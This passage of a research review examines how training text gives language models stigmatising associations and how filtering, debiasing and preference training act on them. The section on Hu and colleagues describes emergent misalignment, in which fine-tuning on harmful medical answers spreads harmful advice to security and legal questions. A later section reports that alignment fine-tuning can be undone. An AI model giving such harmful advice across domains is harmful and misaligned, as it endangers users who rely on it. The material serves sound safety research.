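Bhargava and colleagues compared four sets of articles: 5,000 training articles with the label, 5,000 without it, 437 articles that Black American news outlets published in April 2023, and 8,163 from national outlets in the same month. From each set they took 20 articles that scored above 0.2, the probability at which their tool displays a label, and analysed them with a method called LIME. LIME made 1,000 slightly altered copies of each article, recorded how the score changed, and used the changes to estimate how far each word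 pushed the score up or down. The researchers also read the 25 highest-scoring articles in each set.

The words "racial", "racism", "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women" all raised the classifier's score. This fits how the staff had labelled articles, since 17 per cent of those labelled "blacks" were also labelled "discrimination". In the labelled training articles and in the national news of 2023, the highest-scoring stories were often about police, courts and racism. The top stories from Black outlets covered a wider range of subjects. Among stories that passed the threshold, those from Black outlets scored lower than those in the other three sets. The classifier seems to have learned when the Times treated Black people as a subject, which doesn't reliably indicate what Black editors choose to cover.

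Its mistakes on recent news follow the same pattern. A CNN story about hatred of Asian Americans during the pandemic scored 0.04, while a Fox News story on the same subject scored 0.35, mainly because it contained the word "racism". Three of four stories about Black Lives Matter scored between 0.65 and 0.77, mainly because of the word "Black". The fourth mostly used the abbreviation "BLM", which was not in use before 2007, and scored 0.02. Savage (2025), in *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools*, reports that the model missed stories that used only "BLM", but that finding rests on this one article. Because these few stories were hand-picked, they can't show how often the model makes such mistakes.

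It is also unclear whether the Times labels, the Google News embeddings, or both led the classifier to group Hispanic people and women with Black Americans. To find out, someone would have to retrain the classifier with either the labels or the embeddings replaced.

### Matching a model's stigma to its text

Mina, Falcão and Gonzalez-Agirre (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Intrinsic Stigma in Masked Language Models*, examined attitudes to illness in two masked language models, which fill in blanks as BERT does. One was trained on English posts from Reddit communities, mostly about mental health, and the other on Spanish biomedical and clinical text. The researchers adapted a psychological questionnaire that measures stigma. Its 27 items describe reactions to a man with schizophrenia and cover nine dimensions, including anger, fear, blame, pity and segregation. In "I would feel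 aggravated by Harry", for example, they replaced Harry with someone "who has" a blank. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to mental and physical illnesses in the blank.

The Reddit model gave mental illnesses higher scores on every dimension except avoidance, where the difference was not significant. The Spanish model gave them higher scores for avoidance, blame, coercion and segregation, but lower scores for anger, dangerousness, help and pity. The test sentences were literal, so these results concern stigmatising attitudes rather than metaphors.

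Word frequency is a simpler possible explanation for the Reddit result. A model trained mostly on text about depression and anxiety may put those words in any blank that calls for an illness. The Reddit model also favoured mental illnesses in the sentences about help, as one would expect if word frequency were part of the cause. Frequency alone can't explain the mixed pattern in the Spanish model.

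Mina and colleagues then looked for the stereotypes in the text. They scored sentences that mention an illness for warmth and competence, which psychologists use to describe how people see a group. People tend to pity groups they see as warm but incompetent, and to feel contempt for groups they see as neither warm nor competent. In both collections, sentences about physical illness tended to score higher for warmth than sentences about mental illness. The developers of the Reddit model couldn't share their exact data, so the researchers used a collection that overlapped with it. The scoring also couldn't separate attitudes towards an illness from attitudes towards the people who have it. It didn't explain why the Spanish model linked mental illness to coercion but physical illness to anger, because sentences about both had similar scores.

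Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, had earlier found a similar match for ethnicity. They gave a question-answering model 294,000 questions covering 15 ethnicities. In one, the model had to say which of two women taking a class together, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The model's answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and among the least favourable for "Arab". The model was built on another that had been trained on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages with 156 billion tokens. In C4, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7 per cent for "Arab". The gap shrank to 4.5 points in New York Times articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles. Dodge and colleagues say they did not show a causal link. They suggest that a different choice of websites might reduce the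 bias, but testing that would mean training new models.

### Poetry before harmful fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues changed the metaphors in the training text, but they measured harmful advice, such as unsafe tips about passwords or medicines, rather than stigma. They built on a known effect called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow field can start giving bad answers in unrelated fields. They suspected that metaphors help this effect spread, because a metaphor uses the language of one field in another. For example, "bypass" literally means going round a physical obstacle. A model trained on bad medical advice that uses the word to mean getting round a safeguard might apply the same idea to computer security.

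In their first experiment, they continued the pretraining of two reasoning models on 42,700 poems, which are rich in metaphor and unrelated to medical or legal advice. They then fine-tuned these models, along with copies not trained on the poems, on harmful but innocent-looking answers in a single field. All the models then answered questions from other fields and from TruthfulQA, a set designed to draw out common false beliefs.

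In a second experiment, the researchers left out the poems and changed the fine-tuning text. They used a program to find 49,772 metaphors in about 19,000 harmful medical answers and replaced each with a blank. For comparison, they blanked out the same number of randomly chosen tokens in another copy. The table gives the share of seriously harmful answers from the larger model, Qwen3-32B, after fine-tuning on medical answers.

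| Questions | No poetry | Poetry | Random masking | Metaphor masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 13.5% | 45.0% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Security | 24.5% | 53.8% | 47.1% | 28.8% |
| Legal | 23.8% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 19.3% |

The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the models in the second went through the fine-tuning data 20 times instead of 10. Without poetry or metaphor masking, Qwen3-32B gave harmful security answers 2.3 per cent of the time after one pass through the data and 47.1 per cent after 20. The large gaps therefore come from unusually heavy training on harmful text.

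The poetry effect is large, but the comparison models had no extra pretraining. Part of the increase could therefore come from more training on any text, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training. A better comparison would be with models trained on an equal amount of plain prose.

Hu and colleagues ran a further test on the smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which they fine-tuned on harmful legal answers. They masked the metaphors in the poems before training the model on them. The share of harmful answers to security questions was 7.0 per cent without poetry, 12.9 per cent with masked poetry and 16.4 per cent with full poetry. For medical questions, the figures were 24.4, 28.5 and 33.8 per cent. Masking removed 37 per cent of the increase for security questions and 56 per cent for medical questions. The rest must come from something else in the poems,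 from metaphors that the program missed, or from the extra training itself. This test also had no version with random words masked, so some of the reduction may be due to the blanks rather than the missing metaphors.

### How far the masking result can be trusted

The masking experiment has the better control, since both copies of the data contain the same number of blanks. For Qwen3-32B, the 18-point gap on security questions is too large to be due to chance in a test of 400 questions, and the 9-point gap on legal questions probably is too. The 2.6-point gap on TruthfulQA could easily be due to chance, as could the DeepSeek model's gaps, which ranged from 1.8 to 4.8 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models may be more sensitive to metaphor, which is at most a reasonable guess given how few models were tested. A smaller Qwen model did show a smaller gap on legal questions, 2.6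 points against 8.7.

Another difference is that many randomly masked tokens will be punctuation or words such as "the" and "of", while metaphors are usually verbs, nouns and adjectives. Masking metaphors may therefore weaken the harmful lessons just by removing more of the content. Masking an equal number of literal verbs and nouns would test this.

Qwen3-32B itself identified the metaphors, using written instructions and 36 examples. On a standard collection of texts that experts had annotated, 49 per cent of the words it marked were metaphors, and it found 45 per cent of the metaphors the experts had marked. Hu and colleagues rightly point out that missed metaphors make the measured effect smaller. But the "metaphor" blanks probably also cover a good deal of literal language, since about half the words the model marked on that collection were not metaphors. The definition of metaphor was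 also broad, and its examples include "feeling really down" and "valuable" work, neither of which is stigmatising.

Qwen3-32B also graded the answers. It rated each on a five-step scale of harm, and the percentages above count the top two steps, "major" and "critical". The researchers checked 100 of its ratings from each masking condition by hand. Its ratings were within one step of the human ratings in 94 cases after random masking and 90 after metaphor masking, but matched them exactly in only 74 and 61. These errors seem to have hidden part of the effect. In these samples, the human raters put 66 answers in the top two steps after random masking and 37 after metaphor masking, a difference of 29. Qwen3-32B put 54 and 42 there, a difference of 12.

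Metaphors also seemed to help the effect of good answers carry over to other fields. When Hu and colleagues tried to repair a harmful model with ten good medical answers, it still gave critically harmful answers to 16.5 per cent of questions from other fields after random masking, and to 24.5 per cent after metaphor masking. With 100 good answers, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points. In a smaller test, they put good answers in the model's instructions and changed single metaphors. Calling pain the body's "dashboard check engine light" instead of its "warning system" cut the share of critically harmful answers from 40 to 20 per cent. Changing fitness from a "journey" to a "voyage across the Pacific" raised it from 20 to 40 per cent. These are large changes for a single phrase, and the test needs repeating with many more examples.

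If the results hold, ordinary metaphors can carry a lesson, good or bad, from one subject to another. Water metaphors for migrants might work the same way, so that a model that has learned to hold back floods recommends walls to keep migrants out. These experiments don't test that. Testing it would require training models on two sets of news articles about migration, identical except for their metaphors, and comparing the policies the models recommend. Hu and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models, which are a separate kind of evidence.

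### What a list of bad words removes

Researchers may mask single words, but developers are more likely to remove whole documents. C4 is the best-known example of how this can go wrong. Its creators discarded every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, which a company had first drawn up to keep such words out of search suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the collection without this step, compared the two versions, and found that the list had removed about 30 million pages, containing 42 billion of 198 billion tokens.

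Much of the removed text was harmless. The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic, and only 31 per cent fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22 per cent of those with "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

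The list also removed pages in some dialects more often than in others. Using a program that estimates a page's dialect from its wording, the researchers found that the list had removed 42 per cent of pages classed as African American English, 32 per cent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2 per cent of those classed as White-aligned English. The program was trained on tweets and census data, so it may misclassify longer web pages, but the differences are large. Dodge and colleagues advised against using such lists at all and noted that hateful writing often contains no listed word. A list like this can therefore remove a gay writer's account of his wedding but keep an article about a "flood" of migrants.

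Newer filters do less of this damage, at least to mentions of well-known people. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on web pages from August 2024 and counted the mentions of named people that each one removed. The word list from C4 removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. Perspective, an automated tool that rates how toxic a text is, removed between 0.11 and 0.13 per cent of mentions in every group. The filters that removed the most mentions did not target harmful text. One of them, which kept pages similar to those Reddit users had recommended, removed 44.6 per cent of mentions of Western men and about 33 per cent of mentions of women.

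Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. Their figures support this for the word list and most toxicity filters, but the two quality filters removed more mentions of men. They also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers of recent models usually disclose little about how they filter. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of these losses apply to a particular chatbot.

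### The case for leaving some toxic text in

Filtering the training text makes models less toxic. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) filtered the Pile, a large public collection of text, at several levels of strictness.

The strictest filter reported in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* removed about 9 per cent of the training text. With this filter, the model's combined score for toxic writing fell by 18 per cent, while its ability to recognise toxic text fell by only 1 per cent.

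In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that this lost knowledge matters once developers fine-tune or steer a model. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the training text. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and used Perspective to rate the results from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores on prompts from ToxiGen, a set of harmless and hostile statements about 13 minority groups.

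| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The first row is direct evidence that hostile text makes a model more hostile, since the amount of C4 text stayed the same. In the other rows, where the researchers intervened, adding hostile text made the model less hostile. This benefit was small with ordinary fine-tuning and greatest with steering, which shifts the model's internal numbers away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with about 10 per cent 4chan text and rose again with more.

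Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores what it learns. A model has more features to represent than it has dimensions to put them in, so their directions overlap. If v is the direction of a feature, with length one, its entanglement is the largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of feature i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all j other than i

A value near 1 means that two features almost share a direction, so suppressing one also suppresses the other. In a tiny model that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions, patterns that were rare in training were more entangled than the rest, but became less entangled as the researchers added examples. By analogy, a model trained on little abusive text may store abuse together with something harmless, such as slang, so that steering the model away from abuse also suppresses the slang.

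Steering made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Strong steering raised the prediction error from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 4chan model, but only from 2.60 to 2.88 in the C4 model. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the C4 model under strong steering, because their errors were almost equal, at 2.85 and 2.88. In that comparison, the 4chan model was still much less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8. It was slightly more toxic, at 14.3 against 13.3, on a second set of prompts that researchers had designed to provoke toxic replies.

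The "clean" text in this experiment was also C4, which had already lost many pages by and about minorities. Some of the benefit might come from more discussion of these groups, or more rude language, rather than from abuse itself. Posts that quote an insult to condemn it might work as well as posts that mean it, but Li and colleagues did not compare the two. They also did not measure metaphor, and Perspective would probably give a sentence about a "wave of immigration" a low toxicity score whichever version of the model wrote it.

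### Experiments since the 4chan study

Two studies from 2026 support the idea that a model needs some exposure to harmful material, although neither measured stigma. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model saw only text that had passed a safety filter. The others also saw harmful passages that another model had rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusing harmful requests. The researchers added this material from the start, or after 20 or 60 per cent of training.

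When tested straight after pretraining with the usual way of picking words, the model trained only on safe text complied with harmful requests most often. The safest models were those first given the rewritten material after 20 or 60 per cent of training. Sam and colleagues present this as complementing the 4chan result, but the comparison is loose because the rewritten passages are very different from raw forum abuse. Their safe-only model was also given no examples of refusal during pretraining, so its poor result can't be attributed to a lack of harmful text alone. If anything, the study suggests that developers can remove the abuse from training text while keeping the knowledge it contains.

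*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for how models behave as AI systems. Adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well improved behaviour more than only removing discussion of AI systems that behave badly. Many of the added documents describe a system that considers a bad action and decides against it. The equivalent for stigma might be an article that explains what is wrong with the vermin metaphor.

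A finding in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) seems to contradict the 4chan result. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. These models learned to refuse medical questions better than a model that had seen all the text. The results may differ because the tasks do. A model only has to recognise the subject to refuse a medical question, but to avoid demeaning a patient in its own writing, it has to tell one way of describing the patient from another, and it may need examples of both. Rathi and Radford also distinguish removing a capability from reducing toxicity, and cite earlier findings that less toxic training text makes models harder to train on toxic questions.

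The method is still relevant to metaphor because it works on single tokens. In one version, the model reads the whole document but is not trained to predict the unwanted tokens. In another, a placeholder also replaces those tokens. For the largest models, the second version reduced medical performance far more than removing whole documents did. A model trained on unfiltered text could match the second version's performance with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth when whole documents were removed. A developer could in principle keep an article about migration without training the model to predict "flood" in it, and leave weather reports unchanged.

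That would depend on a program that can find the right tokens, and the one Hu and colleagues used missed more than half of the metaphors that experts had marked. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still work if developers set it to remove more text and train the language model for longer, but the stricter setting also removes more harmless language. Missing even a few phrases could matter. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from short quotations in English pages, although its developers had meant to train it only on English.

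Developers can also rewrite hostile text instead of removing it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that models trained on rewritten text were much less toxic and performed about as well on other tasks. But the rewriting sometimes weakened sarcasm, emotional intensity and rhetorical expression. This is a particular problem for posts that quote a metaphor such as "infestation" to attack it, because a rewrite could remove the mockery.

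## What stays inside a model after debiasing

Filtering and rewriting never remove all the demeaning text, so developers also try to change what a model has learned from it. If the model then stops producing a stereotype, they may have removed the association or only kept it out of the model's answers. The answers alone often don't show which happened, so researchers examine the numbers inside the model. The studies described here measured gender stereotypes, racial associations and open abuse. None was designed to test metaphor, although one may have measured a metaphor by accident.

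### Measuring a bias in word embeddings

The oldest evidence comes from systems that gave each word a single embedding, whatever sentence it appeared in. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) reported that embeddings trained on web text reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had found in people. Some were harmless, such as a preference for flowers over insects, while others concerned race and gender.

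Their method, the Word Embedding Association Test, imitates a psychological test that times people as they pair ideas. In place of reaction times it uses the cosine between two words' embeddings as a measure of similarity. Suppose X is a set of men's names, Y a set of women's names, A a set of career words and B a set of family words. Each name w gets a score:

s(w) = average cosine with the words in A − average cosine with the words in B

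If "John" averages 0.30 with the career words and 0.20 with the family words, its score is 0.10. The test then compares the two sets of names:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s across all the names

A positive d means the men's names are closer to the career words. To test whether chance could explain the difference, a program shuffles the names between X and Y many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the real ones.

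The result depends heavily on the word lists. In *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) found no significant link between men and work or women and family, even in embeddings where the original researchers had found one. They suspect this is because they used words such as "he" and "she" instead of names. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports that other researchers have proved that the test systematically overestimates bias.

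A researcher could adapt the test to metaphor by comparing how strongly a model associates "migrants" and "tourists" with water words. But news reports often describe migrants crossing the sea in boats, so a high score might reflect literal mentions of water rather than metaphor.

### Subtracting a bias direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, developed the best-known way to remove such a bias. They took the paper's title from an analogy that embeddings trained on Google News had completed. To find a gender direction, they calculated the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and took the single direction that accounted for most of the variation among them. Their method, hard debiasing, then applies the subtraction described earlier to every supposedly neutral word:

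w′ = w − (w · b)b

Here w is the word's embedding and b is the gender direction. The full method also rescales each result to length one and adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both.

An invented example with three dimensions shows what the subtraction leaves behind. Let the first dimension be the gender direction, so that b = (1, 0, 0), with positive numbers for words associated with women:

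- nurse = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- receptionist = (0.6, 0.64, 0.48)
- captain = (−0.6, −0.48, 0.64)

Subtraction sets the first number to zero in all three and leaves the others unchanged. The table gives the cosine for each pair, which rescaling doesn't affect.

| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse, receptionist | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| receptionist, captain | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| nurse, captain | −0.74 | −0.60 |

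None of the words now leans towards either gender, so a test along the gender direction would show no bias. But "nurse" and "receptionist" are still close neighbours, and "captain" is still far from "nurse". "Nurse" and "receptionist" stay close because they are also alike in the second dimension, which might reflect something like work with appointments.

Bolukbasi and colleagues were aware of this problem and called it indirect bias. In their embeddings, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". They measured how much of the similarity between two words is lost when the gender direction is removed. The share was 67 per cent for "receptionist" and "softball", whereas it is only 8 per cent for "nurse" and "receptionist" in the example above. They also warned that two words with the same gender bias can be similar for good reasons, as "mathematician" and "geometry" are.

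### What researchers could recover

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether words in real embeddings still group by their original gender bias after debiasing. They took the 500 words with the strongest male bias and the 500 with the strongest female bias before debiasing, leaving out words gendered by definition, such as "mother". A program then sorted the debiased embeddings into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the words' original gender bias 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

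They also trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words to predict each word's original bias, and tested it on 4,000 others. The classifier was right for 88.9 per cent of them, compared with 98.3 per cent using the untreated embeddings. A rival method, which trains new embeddings with most of the gender information in one removable number, did no better. With that method, the groups matched gender 85.6 per cent of the time, and the classifier was right for 96.5 per cent of words.

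Gonen and Goldberg concluded that both methods mostly hide the bias. They worried that a program for screening job applications could still learn to favour men from words that merely tend to appear in men's applications, but they didn't test such a program. Some of the similarities they recovered also reflect ordinary meaning. Words for clothes or sports resemble one another for reasons other than gender, and an embedding without those similarities would be useless. The experiments therefore show that a program can still recover the old bias, but not how much harm that would do.

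### The Financial Conduct Authority's pilot

Dwyer and colleagues extended the test beyond gender. They applied hard debiasing for gender, age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background to six sets of embeddings, including some produced by BERT and GPT-2. A classifier could still predict a word's original bias with at least 77 per cent accuracy in every case, and with 92 per cent accuracy for gender in the GloVe embeddings.

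They also had the embeddings complete 95 analogies, such as "able is to finance as disabled is to …", which GloVe completed with "welfare". The table shows how many answers they judged biased across all six sets, with the largest increase first.

| Characteristic | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | 28 | 78 |
| Socioeconomic background | 19 | 54 |
| Ethnicity | 10 | 32 |
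| Region | 8 | 17 |
| Age | 7 | 10 |
| Gender | 15 | 14 |

Debiasing seems to have damaged the embeddings more than it made them prejudiced. Wrong answers also became more common, rising from 33 to 66 in GloVe and from 4 to 35 in the sentence model SBERT. After debiasing, GPT-2's embeddings produced "uncle" for every analogy about men and women. Another set of embeddings produced "unemployed" for ten of the 15 analogies about rich and poor people, and each of those answers could count as biased. The researchers applied the six corrections one after another, so the damage may have accumulated.

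The word pairs used to find a disability direction were another problem. They contrasted "disabled" with "able", but also "weakness" with "strength" and "handicap" with "advantage". Building a direction from such pairs assumes from the start that disability is a form of weakness. Anyone defining a direction for a metaphor would face the same difficulty, because they would have to decide in advance which words belong to it.

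In the pilot, debiasing usually removed the stereotypes that the Word Embedding Association Test had detected, but this is much less reassuring when a classifier can still recover the bias from the same embeddings.

In *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022) tried to correct whole sentences instead of single words. They fine-tuned BERT so that its representations of Black Americans' and Mexican American women's names would no longer lean towards words for coldness or incompetence. They tested it on names kept out of the training and describe the result as largely successful, but the main test used the same warmth and competence words as the training. A classifier like Gonen and Goldberg's would be a stricter check.

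### Toxic directions after preference training

Chatbot developers rarely edit embeddings and rely more on training models to produce the answers people prefer. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what this training changes inside GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They studied toxic language, mostly swearing and insults.

Each of the model's 24 layers contains a block of 4,096 units, often called neurons. Every unit has a fixed vector v, and the block adds these vectors together after multiplying each by an activation m:

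block output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

The activations depend on the text the model is processing, while the vectors change only if training changes the weights. Each vector makes some words more likely to come next and others less likely.

Lee and colleagues looked for the vectors that promote abuse by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. The probe learned to separate toxic from non-toxic online comments with 94 per cent accuracy, and this gave the researchers a direction for toxicity. Many of the vectors closest to that direction promoted obscenities. Others promoted ordinary words, including "delusional" and "arrogant" for one vector and "losers", "filthy" and "apes" for another.

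The researchers then trained the model on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not, using direct preference optimisation. This common method made the non-toxic continuation more likely and the toxic one less likely, relative to the original model. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The toxic vectors were almost unchanged after training. Across the whole model, the weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99. But the activations had changed, because many tiny adjustments in earlier layers moved the model's representation of the text away from the region that triggers the toxic vectors, so the model bypassed them.

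Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later found this explanation incomplete (*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, 2024). They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. Then, in the versions from before this training, they set only the 256 units most closely aligned with toxicity to their post-training activations. If lower activation in these units explained the improvement, this change should have reproduced most of it, but it reproduced 24 per cent in GPT-2, 17 per cent in Mistral-7B, 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 2 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

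The rest of the reduction came from small shifts in activation across all the units. Between 52 and 58 per cent of units made the model less toxic and the others made it more toxic, but the net effect was less toxicity. Some of the useful shifts strengthened the effect of vectors that point away from abuse. The vectors again hardly changed, so the old material remained in all four models. It is spread across too many neurons for a developer to remove it by deleting a few.

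Both studies used fairly small models and one narrow kind of training. Commercial chatbots go through longer and more varied training, which may change more of what is inside them.

### Why a correction may not last

Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, and Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this makes its effects easy to undo. They call a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour elasticity, and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. When new training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier set of text changes in inverse proportion to the size of that set:

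size of pretraining set × change in fit = size of fine-tuning set × change in fit

If the pretraining set is a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning set, the model's fit to the fine-tuning set changes a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining set. Ji and colleagues derived this rule by treating a model as a program that compresses text and assuming the sets are unrelated and follow a particular statistical pattern. Real training data may not meet those conditions.

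In one experiment on small open models, researchers saved copies of a model at successive stages of fine-tuning, then trained later copies to answer like earlier ones and earlier copies to answer like later ones. Training towards the earlier copies always produced a lower training error. The difference was sometimes clear (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721).

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models with the most positive training initially wrote the most positive text but lost that tone fastest. The decline then slowed, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were nearing their pretrained state. They found the same pattern when they used safe and unsafe answers instead of reviews. The effect was stronger in larger models and in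 versions of one model with more pretraining.

The researchers trained these models on examples of the opposite behaviour, so the models didn't drift back by themselves. If a model starts with a very positive tone, its tone can also drop further. A better test for stigma would use further training unrelated to the original correction. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a debiased model to write discharge summaries, using records that contain words such as "claims" and "noncompliant". Ji and colleagues' theory predicts that the old wording would return quickly, but they didn't test stigmatising language.

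### When a model represents "black" as a colour

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, provide the closest evidence on ordinary words with more than one sense. They compared Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, before and after alignment, the fine-tuning meant to make a model helpful and safe. In direct prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In indirect prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself. The other words concerned guilt and innocence, or good and bad traits.

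| Prompts using "black" and "white" | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: biased answers | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect: "black" paired with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Random pairing would have given an indirect figure of about 50 per cent. Alignment made the model much less likely to endorse the stereotype, but more likely to produce the same pairing when nobody mentioned race.

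Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model treats "black" as a colour in these prompts, so whatever it has learned about avoiding racism doesn't take effect. When they used names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", the indirect figure fell to 38.5 per cent. When they stated that the words were colours, the figure was 93.6 per cent, almost the same as with no explanation.

They looked for this difference inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took its internal representation of "black" or "white" from an indirect prompt and inserted it into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They then measured how the answer changed. In the aligned version, the inserted representation favoured "color" over "race" by 0.188 on average. In the version before alignment, it favoured "race" by only 0.022.

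The researchers then tested whether changing the representation would change the pairings. In the aligned 8B model, "black" went with the negative word in 97.3 per cent of indirect prompts. The figure fell to 71.2 per cent when they replaced the model's representation of the two words with one taken from the phrase "Race: black and white". It fell to 42.4 per cent when they fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that paired ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" with answers that treated the words as race. Changes to the early layers worked best. Fine-tuning all the layers, or only the later ones, raised the share of prompts without a clear answer from 0.7 per cent to about 17 per cent.

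These interventions are good evidence that the representation affects the pairing, but it is less certain that the pairing reflects an attitude to Black people. English uses black for guilt and wickedness, as in "a black mark" and "black-hearted", and many guns are literally black. A model that represents the word as a colour may therefore be reproducing a conventional metaphor. Sun and colleagues counted an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, so their figures may include such metaphors. The result for names supports the metaphor explanation, since the aligned model linked the Black names with the negative words less often than chance would predict.

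The 8B model is also an imperfect substitute for the 70B one. After alignment, it still gave biased answers to 61.1 per cent of the direct prompts, compared with 8.1 per cent for the larger model. The explanation may hold for both, but Sun and colleagues found most of the internal evidence in the 8B model, where alignment had worked less well.

### Are metaphors harder to remove than slurs?

Stigmatising metaphors are probably harder to remove from a model than slurs and other open abuse, for two main reasons. They use ordinary words that the model needs for other purposes, whereas slurs have few innocent uses. Metaphors for a group may also point in many directions inside the model, while abuse of that group may lie roughly along one.

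The argument about ordinary words is strongest for older embeddings, which have a single vector for all of a word's senses. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe this problem using the word "grandfather". If "grandfather" and "grandmother" become equally close to every neutral word, the embedding no longer captures the fact that only "grandfather" is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation". Removing the association with water from "flood" would likewise damage the word's meaning in a weather report.

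This limitation is weaker in current models, because they adjust a word's representation to its sentence. A developer could in principle change how a model represents "flood" next to "migrants" without changing it next to "river". Sun and colleagues' experiments confirm that the sense a model represents can affect its output, and that developers can change that sense. They also show a danger, since training against the offensive sense may make the model less likely to recognise it when the context is ambiguous. A model might similarly learn to avoid calling migrants a flood when the subject is prejudice, but still call them one in a report on housing. This is an inference that none of these studies tested.

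Some ordinary words do lie close to open abuse. Lee and colleagues' toxic vectors promoted "filthy" and "apes", which somewhat supports the idea that training against slurs also suppresses vermin metaphors. In one of their examples, the model's five most likely continuations of "You are such a piece of" included the metaphors "trash" and "garbage" before training. After training, the top five still included "trash" and a common swear word, but not "garbage". A single prompt proves little, but here the metaphor persisted about as much as the obscenity.

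The argument about directions is backed by more measurements, but only for social groups and toxicity. In Dwyer and colleagues' pilot, the direction for each characteristic explained at most 40 per cent of the variation among its word pairs, except in GPT-2. This included gender, so a poor fit to a single direction is not unique to metaphor. Toxicity fits a single direction better. Lee and colleagues roughly halved GPT-2's toxicity score, from 0.453 to 0.245, by subtracting one direction as the model wrote. In all four models, Yang and colleagues reduced toxicity more than preference training did by shifting activations according to whether each unit pointed towards or away from one toxicity direction. Some of the stronger versions made the models' ordinary text worse.

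A comparable test for metaphor would start with pairs of sentences such as "migrants poured into the city" and "migrants moved to the city", with similar pairs for vermin, war and the other source domains. For each domain, researchers could average the differences between the model's representations of the paired sentences to get a direction, then check whether the direction for water also separates the vermin sentences from their literal versions. If it does, metaphors that present migrants as a threat may share a direction that a developer can suppress. If not, each domain would need its own correction, and those corrections would miss new metaphors. The test would also have to include "tourists poured into the city", because the direction might otherwise represent large crowds.

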